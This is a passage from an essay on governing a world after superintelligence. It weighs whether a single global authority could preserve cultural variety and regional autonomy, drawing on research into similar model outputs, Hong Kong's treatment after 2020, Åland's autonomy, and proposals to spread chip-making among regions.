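Buying AI models from different companies may not preserve variety. In 2025 Liwei Jiang and colleagues found that language models from different developers gave strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions. Some countries have sponsored their own models, such as Switzerland's Apertus, but developers everywhere rely on much of the same internet text. Ramsahoye proposes a virtual parliament in which AI systems would represent different cultures, but this would add little variety if the members were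 versions of one model playing different roles.

The promise of autonomy is the hardest to secure. In a 1984 treaty with Britain, China promised that Hong Kong would keep its way of life for 50 years after 1997. In 2020 the Chinese government imposed a national security law on the city, and the authorities have since imprisoned many opposition politicians. Britain called the law a breach of the treaty but could not reverse it. Instead it offered a new visa, and more than 150,000 people from Hong Kong had used it to move to Britain by 2025. If a singleton broke the same promise, its people would have no other state to move to.

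Autonomy has lasted much longer in Åland, a group of Swedish-speaking islands that belongs to Finland under a League of Nations decision of 1921. Finland's parliament cannot change the law on Åland's autonomy unless the islands' parliament agrees. But Finland is a democracy with independent courts, and it has good reasons to stay friendly with Sweden. A central government with no neighbours and an army of machines could ignore a veto more easily.

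Regions would be safer if the centre could not function without them. MacAskill suggests that democratic allies of the United States expand their share of chip-making and build more data centres, so that one country does not end up with all the power after superintelligence. A world federation could likewise divide chip factories and the control of its armed forces among its regions. But if the regions could then resist the centre, the federation would no longer be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, and war would again be possible.
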